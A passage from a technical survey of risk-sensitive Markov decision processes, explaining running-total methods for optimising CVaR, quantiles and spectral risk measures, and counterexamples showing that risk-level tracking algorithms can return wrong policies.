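| 80 | 40 | 32 | B | 16 | 40 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | B | 20 | 50 |
| 120 | 80 | 60 | B | 40 | 20 |

The choice at D changes from A to B at b = 66⅔. The highest value is 50, at b = 100, and the policy for that threshold chooses B.

The person must keep to this threshold after she reaches D. If she recomputes the CVaR of her options there, at level 0.4, she will switch to A. Bäuerle and Ott point out that someone could express her aversion to risk by choosing b instead of α. Her remaining threshold at D is then still 100, and she still wants B.

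### When the running total changes the action

In this tree the running total at D is always zero, so the threshold does all the work. A small change shows what the memory is for. Suppose the chance event at the start pays 0 or 60 with equal probability, and the person goes on to D in both cases. In an MDP this is a single state, and a Markov policy must choose the same option in it whatever she has earned. A policy that remembers the first payment has four possibilities:

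| After earning 0 | After earning 60 | CVaR at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 |
| A | B | 40 |
| B | A | 50 |
| B | B | 30 |

The best plan is to gamble after the bad start and play safe after the good one, which no Markov policy can do. The recursion finds this plan at b = 100. After earning nothing, the person has a remaining threshold of 100, which is above 66⅔, so she takes B. After earning 60, her remaining threshold is 40, so she takes A.

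### One sweep for every threshold and every level

A single backward sweep gives the lowest mean shortfall for every threshold b, because b matters only as the starting value of c, and the table W covers all values of c. Bäuerle and Ott compute their numerical example this way, although they call the practical computation "quite hard" and count one MDP for every threshold the planner tries.

The level α does not appear in the recursion either, so the same table works for every degree of risk aversion. For the original tree, the mean shortfalls at b = 40 and b = 100 are 0 and 20. At α = 0.3, the two thresholds give values of 40 and 100 − 20/0.3 ≈ 33, so the plan with A is better. The plans tie at α = 1/3, and the plan with B is better for every larger α.

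The search over b can stop at a local maximum. For a fixed policy, b − E[(b − X)₊]/α is concave in b and has one peak. But the planner takes the best policy at each b, and the pointwise maximum of several concave functions can have several peaks. In the table above, the value rises to 40 at b = 40, falls to 33⅓ at b = 66⅔, rises to 50 at b = 100, and falls from there on. A search that starts at b = 50 and always moves uphill stops at b = 40 and returns the wrong plan.

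In a finite problem, the best b is the VaR of the best policy, so it must be one of the possible returns. On the tree, this leaves only 0, 40 and 100 to check, with values of 0, 40 and 50. If there are too many possible returns to list, the planner can search a grid of thresholds instead, because Bäuerle and Ott show that the function's slope never exceeds (1 + α)/α in size. This limit is 3.5 at α = 0.4, so with thresholds spaced 1 apart, the best value on the grid is at most 1.75 below the maximum. Bäuerle and Ott suggest "a suitable bisection procedure", but it would have to use the slope limit to rule out intervals, since plain bisection can settle on the lower peak.

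### Why randomising does not help

For a fixed b, the extended problem is an ordinary MDP in which the goal is to minimise the mean shortfall. Randomising between two actions gives an average of their mean shortfalls, which is never below the smaller of the two. So for every b, including the best one, some deterministic policy that depends on the state, the time and the remaining threshold is optimal.

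On the tree, randomising lowers the CVaR. If the person tosses a fair coin at D, her return is 0 with probability 0.1, 40 with probability 0.25 and 100 with probability 0.65. The CVaR at 0.4 is then 37.5, compared with 40 and 50 for the two deterministic plans, because the worst 40% of outcomes now includes the bad outcomes of both plans.

With infinitely many states or actions, a best action may not exist. Bäuerle and Ott give conditions that guarantee that one exists, mainly that the set of available actions is compact and that the model varies continuously enough.

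### Discounting

With a discount factor γ, the planner has to express the remaining threshold in the money of the next step. If G is the return from the next step onwards, then

(c − r − γG)₊ = γ · ( (c − r)/γ − G )₊.

After a reward r, the threshold c becomes (c − r)/γ, and the shortfall from the next step is multiplied by γ. For example, with γ = 0.9, a person with a threshold of 100 who earns 28 still needs 72 in present terms, which is 80 at the next step.

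Over an infinite horizon, the time drops out and the recursion becomes an equation with the same function on both sides:

W(s, c) = min over a of γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, (c − r(s, a, s′))/γ).

The best policy is now stationary, meaning it uses only the state and the rescaled threshold. Bäuerle and Ott also bound the error from stopping early. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the mean shortfall over T steps differs from the infinite-horizon one by at most γᵀ · r_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and T = 100, the difference is below 0.0003, and even after dividing by α = 0.05 it is about 0.005.

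### A casino example

Bäuerle and Ott tried the method on a gambler who starts with 5 and plays five games. She wins each game with probability 0.8, and before each one she stakes any whole amount up to her capital. Staking everything every time maximizes her mean final capital, but it gives her a 33% chance of ending with 160 and a 67% chance of ending with nothing, since she must win all five games.

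They computed the best policy for twelve levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The estimates for five of the levels are:

| α | Best policy for that α | Always stake everything | Never bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.91 | 36.91 | 5 |
| 0.716 | 16.72 | 9.13 | 5 |
| 0.508 | 12.31 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.186 | 6.50 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.025 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At α = 0.877 the gambler still stakes everything, and at α = 0.025 she never bets, although the odds are strongly in her favour. Between these values, the range of final amounts narrows as α falls.

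### Any expected utility of the return

The shortfall is only one function of the total. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014), Bäuerle and Rieder extend the method to any continuous, strictly increasing utility u. With y as the running total and no discounting, the equation is

V(s, y, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, y + r(s, a, s′), t+1), with V(s, y, T) = u(y).

They credit David Kreps's 1977 work with the idea of summarising the past this way. There is no outer search, because the utility function is given and y starts at zero.

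Discounting adds a complication. The next reward is worth γᵗ times its face value in the total, and for a general utility function the planner cannot rescale this away. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add the current discount factor to the state. Some utilities need less:

| Utility | Extra information without discounting | Extra information with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | none | current discount factor |
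| Power or logarithmic | running total | running total, rescaled |
| Other | running total | running total and current discount factor |

In the exponential case, the discount factor serves as the shrinking risk parameter. Power utility, like the shortfall, needs only one extra number because multiplying every amount by γ multiplies either one by a constant. With a finite horizon, the time determines the discount factor, so a planner who tracks the time doesn't need to store anything more.

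Sometimes the running total doesn't have to be added to the state because the state already contains it. For example, a gambler's capital is her starting money plus her winnings. If she can stake any fraction of it, wins each game with probability 0.8 and has utility √x, Bäuerle and Rieder's solution is to stake 15/17 of her capital, about 88%, in every game. With logarithmic utility, she stakes 60%. Neither fraction depends on her capital or on the number of games left.

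### How large the extended state becomes

In most problems, the original state doesn't include the running total, which can take many values. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are at most 1,001 totals after ten steps. If they are arbitrary real numbers, almost every history can have a different total, and the table becomes as large as the decision tree. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods for discounted problems of this kind reformulate them with a continuous state, then use a grid or an approximate value function (*Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*).

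Discounting also seems to make the total grow rapidly, because dividing by γ at every step multiplies any remaining threshold. At γ = 0.9, the factor after 50 steps is about 194. The growth is milder over a finite horizon without discounting. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same construction with costs between 0 and 1, so the total after t steps lies between 0 and t.

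When rewards are bounded, the planner has to work out the table only for thresholds between the lowest and highest returns still possible. If c is above the highest, the return falls short under every policy, so minimising the mean shortfall is the same as maximising the mean return. If c is below the lowest, the shortfall is zero under every policy.

In the second case, a person who is certain to clear her threshold is indifferent between all her actions, even if one of them gives a higher reward in every outcome, because improvements above the quantile don't affect CVaR. The planner can break such ties by choosing the action with the highest mean, without lowering CVaR.

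If rewards are unbounded, these limits disappear. Uğurlu (2015), in *Controlled Markov Decision Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs*, proves that optimal policies exist over an infinite horizon with possibly unbounded costs, but he chooses the threshold "heuristically" in advance. On the tree, fixing b = 40 would give the plan with A and a CVaR of 40, even though a CVaR of 50 is achievable.

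### A reward signal that arrives only at the end

The recursion for W contains no reward term. Rewards only move the threshold, and the planner incurs the entire shortfall at the last step. Backward induction still works if the model is known. But a program that learns from experience has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a shortfall it observes much later, and an infinite horizon has no last step. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that researchers have resorted to capping returns or varying the level of risk during training.

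They also note that, over an infinite horizon, the equation has a false solution, W = 0, which satisfies it for every state and threshold because both sides are then zero. This is the only bounded solution, but the correct W is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as c grows. Bäuerle and Ott avoid the false solution by starting from (c)₊ and admitting only functions that have the right shape for extreme thresholds. Their method then converges, but a learning program that starts with a table of zeros, as such programs usually do, would stay at zero. It is also unclear how to impose the required shape on a neural network.

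The remedy of Muni and colleagues is to measure progress instead of the final shortfall. If all rewards stopped now, a person with remaining threshold c would have a shortfall of (c)₊. Let

J(s, c) = (c)₊ − W(s, c)

be the largest average reduction in this shortfall that future rewards can bring about. Substituting this into the equation for W gives, for a reward r that depends on the state and action,

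J(s, c) = max over a of { (c)₊ − (c − r)₊ + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′, (c − r)/γ) }.

The first two terms together form a new reward for each step, equal to the amount by which r reduces the shortfall. A reward of 40 counts in full when the threshold is 100, but a reward of 100 counts as only 40 when the threshold is 40, because the other 60 is above the threshold.

Muni and colleagues illustrate the redistribution with rewards of 1, −3, 1 and then zeros, with γ = 0.5 and a starting threshold of 0. The new rewards are 0, −1, 1 and then zeros. The first reward becomes 0 because it lifts the discounted total above the threshold. The loss then takes the total below the threshold, and the third reward recovers part of the gap. The discounted sum of the new rewards is −0.25, which matches the shortfall in the original return of 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. In the original method, the learner would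 have seen a reward of zero at each of these steps.

Nothing about the objective has changed. In a sum over the whole path, each intermediate shortfall appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first and the last remain. The optimal CVaR is

max over b of { b − (b)₊/α + J(s₀, b)/α },

where s₀ is the initial state.

### Contraction and the error of a grid

J is bounded, unlike W. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, no return exceeds R = r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so future rewards can change the shortfall by at most R. J equals the highest mean return when c is above R and zero when c is below −R, so the planner can reset any threshold outside the interval from −R to R to the nearest endpoint without changing J. Doing the same with W would change its value, because W keeps growing with c.

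Muni and colleagues prove that the right-hand side of the new equation is a contraction on bounded functions. If two guesses for J differ by at most ε everywhere, they differ by at most γε after one update. This is because the reward terms are the same for both guesses, averaging and taking a maximum cannot enlarge a difference, and discounting shrinks it by a factor of γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to J from any bounded starting guess, such as a table of zeros.

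A computer still has to replace the continuous threshold with a grid. Muni and colleagues use points spaced Δ apart from −R to R and round the threshold to a grid point after every step. If all rewards have the same sign, rounding in one direction gives a lower bound on the optimal CVaR, and rounding in the other gives an upper bound. Each bound lies within

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

of the optimum. The policy that comes with the lower bound has a true CVaR at least as high as that bound, so it is also this close to the best possible. The condition on signs costs little, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

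The guarantee requires a very fine grid when the decision maker is patient (γ close to 1) or very cautious (small α). To keep the error below 1% of R at α = 0.05, the formula requires about 36,000 grid points per original state when γ = 0.9, and about 400,000 when γ = 0.99. These are worst-case figures, and the error on a particular problem may be much smaller.

### The experiments

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid map that a robot has to cross. Each step uses 1 unit of fuel, entering a crater uses 10, and the robot sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. They solved the problem with 5,000 grid thresholds, first by value iteration, which repeats the update above with a known model, and then by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from observed moves.

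Q-learning can use one observed move to update the estimates for all 5,000 thresholds, because the robot's movement does not depend on c and the new value of c follows from simple arithmetic. Muni and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability one if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In the experiment, they converged after about 50,000 training iterations.

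One run of either algorithm covered all levels from α = 0.01 to α = 1. For each level, Muni and colleagues found the best starting threshold and simulated the resulting policy 10,000 times. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and increasingly took a longer, safer route. At low levels, both algorithms achieved a higher CVaR than the policy that maximises the mean. The two algorithms agreed closely except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy switches from the short route to the long one and Q-learning's results varied more between runs. The gap between the lower and upper bounds also closed as the grid became finer.

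The experiment uses one small map, with a separate table entry for every state and threshold, and comparison with the mean-maximising policy is not a demanding test. A neural network could take the continuous threshold as an input, which would remove the need for a grid, but Muni and colleagues leave that for future work.

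## Why does tracking the risk level give wrong policies?

Tracking a running total can make the table of states very large, and the right grid for the total depends on the size of the rewards and the number of steps. In 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, by Yinlam Chow and colleagues, proposed tracking the current risk level instead. This is a number between 0 and 1, so the same grid can serve any problem. The paper also claimed that the method finds the optimal policy if the grid is fine enough, and that a single run covers every starting risk level. Many researchers adopted the method before Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that it can return a wrong policy no matter how fine the grid is.

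### An adversary who reweights outcomes

The method starts from the reweighting formula for CVaR, known as its dual form:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of E[ξX], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

An adversary who saw the person's policy and then chose the factors ξ to minimize the mean would move all the probability onto the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler showed that the adversary can do this one step at a time. Suppose the first step leads to state s with probability p_s, and the adversary changes this probability to ζ_s. Then

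CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR_{α_s}(X | s), with α_s = αζ_s / p_s,

where the ζ_s sum to one and none exceeds p_s/α.

The new level α_s follows from the limit on reweighting. The adversary may multiply the probability of any complete outcome by at most 1/α. If he multiplies the probability of reaching s by ζ_s/p_s, he can multiply the probabilities within s by at most p_s/(αζ_s), which equals 1/α_s, the limit for CVaR at level α_s. When the adversary reweights optimally, α_s is the share of the outcomes in s that belong to the worst fraction α overall.

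For a fixed policy, this decomposition is exact. Hau and colleagues give a new proof of it and do not dispute the original result.

### The step that fails

Chow and colleagues used the decomposition to choose actions as well. With y as the current risk level, their recursion is

V(s, y, t) = max over a of min over ζ of Σ ζ_{s′} · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, yζ_{s′}/P(s′ | s, a), t+1) ],

where V is zero at the end. When the person chooses an action in s′, the new risk level has already told her how the adversary reweighted the previous step. In the original problem, she must commit to a policy first, and the adversary then responds to it.

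For a problem with one decision after the first chance event, the recursion replaces

max over policies of min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR_{α_s}(X | s)

with

min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · ( max over actions in s of CVaR_{α_s}(X | s) ).

The exchange can never lower the value, because it lets the person adapt her action to ζ. Chow and colleagues assumed that the values before and after the exchange are equal, which is called a saddle-point property.

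Hau and colleagues disprove this with a small example at α = 0.5. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the person can pass, which gives a reward of 0, or bet, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

If she passes, the worst half of her outcomes are all 0, so her CVaR is 0. If she bets, the worst half consists of the 0.2 chance of −50 and 0.3 of the 0.5 chance of 10. Her CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14, so the best policy is to pass.

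Let ζ be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1. Since α and the original probability of state 1 are both 0.5, the risk level in state 1 also equals ζ. The reweighted value is 10 − 10ζ if she passes and the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50 if she bets.

| ζ | Bet | Pass | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
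| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The lowest values in the columns for betting and passing are −14 and 0, which are the correct CVaRs. The lowest value in the last column is 4, which the method computes but no policy achieves. To guarantee 4, the person would have to pass when the adversary's ζ was below 0.6 and bet when it was above 0.6, but she can't observe ζ because the adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR.

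Randomising does not close the gap, because it cannot raise the best achievable CVaR.

A finer grid doesn't help either. The calculation above gives 4 instead of 0 even though it allows every value of ζ between 0 and 1 and involves no rounding, so refining the grid makes the algorithm converge to the wrong number.

The exchange is sometimes harmless. In the tree with node D at α = 0.4, it gives 50, the correct optimum. But the algorithm's output does not show whether the exchange has caused an error.

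### A wrong policy as well as a wrong value

At ζ = 0.6, betting and passing are tied, so a lucky tie-break would still give the right policy. Hau and colleagues therefore construct a second example in which every tie-break fails. States 1 and 2 are again equally likely, and state 2 pays 200. In state 1 there are three actions:

- passing, which pays 0;
- a small bet, which pays −100 or 400 with equal probability;
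- a large bet, for which payoffs of −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75 reproduce the published results.

At α = 0.5, the method computes a value of 100 and ranks passing and the large bet equally, although both have a true CVaR of 0. The small bet has a CVaR of 50, but the method does not select it at any risk level, because at every level either passing or the large bet has a higher CVaR in state 1 considered alone.

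The method can choose a policy that is worse than passing. At α = 0.3, it computes a value of about 33, but if it breaks the tie in favour of the large bet, the true CVaR is about −133, even though passing can never lose anything. Hau and colleagues show that the loss grows without limit as the stakes of the large bet increase, and that the method fails on variants of the example at any risk level strictly between 0 and 1.

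### The algorithms that inherited the claim

Hau and colleagues trace the error through several later works:

- Stanko and Macek (2019) proposed a faster version of the dynamic program and claimed that it was optimal.
- Chapman and colleagues (2019) used the method to analyse the safety of control systems.
- Jin, Schürmann and colleagues (2019) used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers.
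- Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) extended it, without proof, to problems in which the planner is also uncertain about the model.
- Ding and Feinberg (2022) relied on it to compute optimal policies and assumed the saddle-point property implicitly.

Hau and colleagues suggest that researchers missed the error because the recursion works for evaluating a fixed policy. Chapman and colleagues had hinted at the problem in 2019 and 2022, and Hau and colleagues say that comments by Chow himself inspired their paper. The counterexamples do not affect methods based on the running total, which swap the order of two maximisations.

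### EVaR fails even without a choice

Ni and Lai proposed a similar decomposition for EVaR in 2022. Hau and colleagues show that this decomposition is wrong even with only one action. In their example, α = 0.75 and the return is 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the first state. The proposed formula gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, but the true EVaR is about 0.14.

The formula updates the risk level as if the adversary could multiply each probability by at most 1/α. For EVaR, his limit is instead on the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities. The total relative entropy is the amount he uses on the first step plus the average amount he uses afterwards. A correct decomposition therefore lets him choose the levels α_s freely, subject to

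Σ ζ_s · [ log(ζ_s / p_s) − log α_s ] ≤ −log α.

Hau and colleagues prove that this formula correctly evaluates a fixed policy. It still fails when used to choose a policy, because the person's maximum again comes before the adversary's minimum. Optimising EVaR through the entropic risk measure avoids reversing their order.

### Why the computed value is too high

Godbout and Durand (2025) explain when the method fails. For each deterministic policy that depends on the state and the risk level, they compare the value that the recursion computes with the CVaR of the returns that the policy produces. They call the difference the CVaR evaluation gap and prove that it is never negative.

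The gap arises because changing the risk level can change the action. In the second example at α = 0.5, suppose the policy makes the large bet when the level in state 1 is above 0.5 and passes otherwise. In the recursion, the adversary does best by leaving the probabilities unchanged. The level then stays at 0.5, so the person passes, and the computed value is 100, the average of 0 and 200.

In the worst half of this policy's actual outcomes, the process reaches state 1 and the person gets 0, so the policy's true CVaR is 0. To obtain that value, the adversary would have to double the probability of state 1, which would raise the level there to 1. But at level 1 the policy makes the large bet, which has a mean of 300, so the recursion never evaluates passing under the probabilities that are worst for it.

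Godbout and Durand turn this into three conditions on the risk levels assigned to each history:

1. The level must start at α and end at α times the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of the complete history.
2. At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the original probabilities, must equal the current level.
3. The actions in the history must be the ones that the policy chooses at the assigned levels.

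The computed value is correct if and only if some worst-case reweighting of complete histories meets all three conditions. In the example, the first two conditions require a level of 1 in state 1, but the third requires at most 0.5. A Markov policy does not depend on the risk level, so the third condition never restricts it and the gap is always zero.

Some policies that use the risk level also have no gap. One makes the small bet at levels of 0.5 or more and passes below that. For a starting level of 0.5, its computed value and its true CVaR are both 50, which is the best possible true CVaR. But the algorithm maximises the computed value, which favours policies whose values the recursion overstates, so it selects the policy with a computed value of 100 and a true CVaR of 0.

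It is not known whether, for a given starting level, every history-dependent policy has an equivalent policy without a gap. Godbout and Durand also leave open how to detect a gap without first computing the worst-case reweighting of complete histories. That calculation may be as large as the one the recursion was meant to avoid.

### No single policy for every starting level

Even a perfect search could not deliver the promised policy for all starting levels. Godbout and Durand prove this with the same three actions:

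| Starting level α | Pass | Small bet | Large bet | Best action | Risk level in state 1 under the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 | pass | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | small bet | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 100 | 133 | large bet | 0.5 |

In each row, half of the outcomes in state 1 belong to the worst fraction α overall, so the risk level there is 0.5. But the optimal action differs between rows: it can be to pass, make the small bet or make the large bet. A policy based only on the state and the risk level can't make these different choices, whichever algorithm is used to find it.

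Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a policy for a specific starting level instead of one policy for all levels. They still see promise in tracking the risk level because it stays between 0 and 1. They say the running-total method is restricted to one level at a time, but its table serves every level.

### Why VaR is the exception

Tracking the risk level does work for VaR. The best VaR is the highest amount z for which some policy keeps the probability of a return below z to at most α. The person, rather than an adversary, divides this allowed probability of failure among the possible next states. Choosing the policy and choosing the division are therefore both maximisations, so their order does not matter.

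For VaR defined as the upper quantile, Hau and colleagues prove that the following recursion is correct for any finite horizon:

V(s, y, t) = max over a and levels y_{s′} of min over s′ of { r(s, a, s′) + V(s′, y_{s′}, t+1) }.

The levels must lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy Σ P(s′ | s, a) · y_{s′} ≤ y. At the final time, V is zero if y is below 1. If y = 1, V is infinite at every time, because every outcome in that state may count as a failure, so the state no longer limits the result.

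The minimum over next states remains, but it causes no difficulty because the person can choose a separate continuation in each state, and improving one does not make another worse.

The tree with node D shows how the recursion works at α = 0.3. Half the time, the person gets 100 without reaching D, so she needs no allowance for failure on that branch. She can use the entire 0.3 at D, which she reaches with probability 0.5, so the level at D is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At that level, A has a VaR of 40 and B has a VaR of 100, because B's 0.4 chance of zero is within the allowance. The recursion selects B and gives an overall VaR of 100. Ordinary backward induction would select A, because it would compare the options at level 0.3, where A is worth 40 and B is worth 0.

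To carry out the policy, the person starts at α and updates her risk level using the division the recursion selected. Randomising cannot improve the result. But if her level reaches 1, any action satisfies the objective, even a ruinous one, so a sensible planner would add a rule for such states.

### Quantile MDPs and a boundary error

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) had already proposed a recursion of this kind. One backward pass gives the best achievable quantile at every level, so a planner doesn't have to guess a suitable level. The paper compares these values with the quantiles of the policy that maximises the mean. In one example, they differ significantly only at the lowest quantiles, so the mean-maximising policy is already fairly safe. In another, the best achievable values are much higher at every quantile below the median. However, the curve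 of best quantiles does not describe the returns of a single policy, because each point may require a different one.

Hau and colleagues found an error in how Li and colleagues' recursion treats boundaries. Li and colleagues set out to maximise the lower quantile, but their recursion computes the upper quantile. For a problem with one decision, the correction is to require the average of the next levels to be strictly below α and to ignore next states with a level of 1.

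This small difference can change the choice of plan. In the tree with node D, the plan with B returns 0 with probability exactly 0.2 and 100 otherwise. At α = 0.2, its upper quantile is 100 but its lower quantile is 0. The plan with A has a lower quantile of 40, so it is the right choice for maximising the lower quantile, but the uncorrected recursion would select B.

Li and colleagues also applied the quantile version of their algorithm to the timing of HIV treatment and extended the algorithm to an objective they called CVaR. Hau and colleagues point out that, when applied to rewards, the formula for this CVaR gives the mean of the best fraction 1 − α of outcomes, which is not a risk-averse objective. They therefore leave open whether the decomposition is valid for it.

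### Searching over thresholds instead

A planner can also optimise a quantile without tracking the risk level. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, fix a target z and find the policy with the highest probability of reaching it. This is an expected-utility problem, so backward induction solves it exactly if the state includes the running total.

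The best upper quantile is the highest target that some policy can reach with probability at least 1 − α. In the tree with node D, B gives the highest probability of reaching 100, which is 0.8, and A reaches 40 with certainty. At α = 0.3, the person needs a probability of at least 0.7, so she can aim for 100 and choose B. At α = 0.1, she needs at least 0.9, so the best target is 40 and she chooses A.

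For the lower quantile, Gilbert and colleagues use the probability of ending strictly above the target. In a finite problem, the planner must then use the policy computed with the target set to the possible return just below the optimal quantile. Setting the target to the quantile itself maximises the chance of exceeding the quantile, which may not maximise the chance of reaching it.

The search over targets is easier than the search over thresholds for CVaR. The highest achievable probability of reaching a target never increases as the target rises, so bisection works. For CVaR, bisection can settle on a local maximum that is not the global one. If returns span an interval of length 1,000 and an error of 1 is acceptable, ten rounds of bisection are enough to find the target.

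Gilbert and colleagues solve a new problem for each target. When rewards add up without discounting, the planner can instead store the amount still needed to reach the target, so one table covers every target. This table gives the lowest probability of failure for each amount. The risk-level recursion holds the same information in inverse form, as the highest amount for each allowed probability of failure.

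The method does not require numerical rewards, because a quantile depends only on how the possible histories rank from worst to best, not on how much better each is than the last. Without numerical rewards, however, the planner must replace the running total with a record of the history, or at least of every feature that affects its rank.

Over an infinite horizon, the best policy may have to choose different actions on different visits to the same state. Gilbert and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 and the optimistic objective of maximising the 0.95-quantile. In the first state, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a final state with no further reward. With probability 0.1, a risky action gives a reward of 1 and stays in the first state; otherwise, it gives −1 and leads to the final state. Always choosing the safe action gives a 0.95-quantile of 1, and always choosing the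 risky one gives 0.1. Choosing the risky action once and then the safe one gives 1.9.

Without discounting, a stationary policy that uses the state and the running total is sufficient if all rewards are zero or negative, or if all rewards are zero or positive and the best achievable quantile is finite.

### Learning quantile policies from experience

The target formulation also suggests how to apply Q-learning to quantiles. Dividing the risk level among the next states requires their transition probabilities, which a learning program does not have. Maximising the probability of reaching a target is an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for success at the end, so Q-learning can solve it without those probabilities. It estimates the probability of success for each state, time, action and amount still needed. The program can then find the highest target whose estimated probability of success is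 at least 1 − α.

One observed move can update the estimates for every amount, as in the CVaR experiment of Muni and colleagues. But the reward again comes only at the end, and when the probability of success is close to 1 − α over a wide range of targets, a small estimation error can greatly change the chosen target.

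## Which other risk measures reduce to easier problems?

CVaR is a maximum over thresholds of an expected utility, so a planner can fix the threshold, solve for the policy and then search over thresholds. Several other objectives have the same form:

ρ(X) = max over θ of { E[u_θ(X)] + c(θ) }.

Here θ is a parameter, u_θ is a utility function, and c(θ) is a number that does not depend on the policy. For each θ, backward induction on the state and the running total solves the inner problem exactly. EVaR also has this form, but its inner problem is entropic, so backward induction does not need the running total.

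| Objective | What the outer search varies | Inner problem | Running total needed without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of k CVaRs | k thresholds | concave utility with k kinks | yes |
| Any spectral risk measure | a concave function g | expected utility with utility g | yes |
| EVaR | β | entropic risk measure | no |
| Optimized certainty equivalent | an offset b | expected utility of X − b | usually |
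| Mean minus λ times variance | a target b | quadratic utility | yes |

A policy's true value is the maximum over θ, so a wrong θ can only understate it. If a planner stops searching early, the policy's true value is therefore at least the computed value. The risk-level recursion for CVaR, by contrast, can return a value higher than any policy achieves.

The outer search over θ is the difficult part. Alternating between finding the best policy for the current θ and the best θ for that policy never lowers the objective, but it can stop before reaching the best policy. In the tree with node D, with CVaR at 0.4 and a starting threshold of 40, the best policy chooses A. The best threshold for A is again 40, so the alternation stops at a CVaR of 40, although B gives 50.

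### Spectral risk measures

Take a mixture of k CVaRs with levels α₁, …, α_k and weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to one. Each CVaR has its own threshold, and adding up the k formulas gives a single utility function:

g(x) = Σ wᵢ · [ bᵢ − max(bᵢ − x, 0)/αᵢ ].

The function g is concave and piecewise linear, with a kink at each threshold. For an equal mixture of CVaR at 0.2 and CVaR at 0.5, its slope is 3.5 below both thresholds, 1 between them and 0 above them. The mixture is the maximum of E[g(X)] over the thresholds.

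Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, use a version of this formula that Alois Pichler proved for every spectral measure with bounded weights. They minimise costs, so their functions are convex. For rewards, let w(t) be the weight on the t-quantile. Then

ρ(X) = max over increasing concave g of { E[g(X)] + ∫₀¹ min over x of [ w(t)x − g(x) ] dt }.

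Replacing x in the integral by the t-quantile of X cannot lower the integral, and it turns the right-hand side into the spectral value, so no g gives a number above the spectral value. Equality holds when the slope of g at each return x equals the weight at that point of the distribution, g′(x) = w(P(X ≤ x)).

RDU with linear utility and φ(p) = p² is a continuous mixture of CVaRs that puts weight 2(1 − t) on the t-quantile. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, list it in the "dual power" family. The objective is the mean of the worse of two independent draws from the return, because the chance that both draws are at least x is P(X ≥ x)².

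In the tree with node D, suppose the planner begins with the plan that chooses A. The matching g has slope 2 below 40, slope 1 between 40 and 100, and slope 0 above 100. It assigns −55, 25 and 85 to returns of 0, 40 and 100. At D, option A is worth 25 and option B is worth 0.6 × 85 − 0.4 × 55 = 29. Backward induction therefore selects B, which has the higher RDU, 64. The g that matches B has slope 1.6 between 0 and 100, and backward induction with this g selects B again. Alternation therefore finds the optimum in this tree, though it failed for CVaR.

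If the person also has a utility function u, Bäuerle and Glauner's method still works with g(u(x)) as the inner utility. The method requires φ to be convex. With an optimistic φ, the maximum over g becomes a minimum, and the planner can no longer swap the order of this minimum and the optimization over policies.

### One memory, many backward passes

A mixture of k CVaRs has k thresholds but needs only one running total, because a reward of 10 brings the total 10 closer to each threshold. With discounting, the planner also needs the current discount factor, as with other general utility functions. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that the state, the running total and this factor contain everything relevant about the past. With an infinite horizon, for each g, some policy that depends only on these three quantities is optimal.

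For CVaR, one table serves every threshold. With two or more thresholds, the same table still serves if they all move together, but changing the gaps between them changes the shape of g, and the planner has to solve the inner problem again. With 100 candidate values for each threshold, and thresholds that rise with α, the number of backward passes is

| CVaR levels in the mixture | Backward passes |
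|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 5,050 |
| 5 | about 4.4 million |

As with CVaR, the best thresholds in a finite problem are possible returns, so an exhaustive search over these is exact, though practical only for a few levels. (An ordinary mean in the mixture adds no threshold.)

For a continuous mixture, Bäuerle and Glauner prove that a best g exists and approximate it by a piecewise linear function with m evenly spaced points. If returns span an interval of length R and no quantile has a weight above w_max, this approximation changes the optimal value by at most 2 · w_max · R/(m − 1). For φ(p) = p² and returns between 0 and 100, w_max is 2, so using 401 points is enough to guarantee an error of at most 1.

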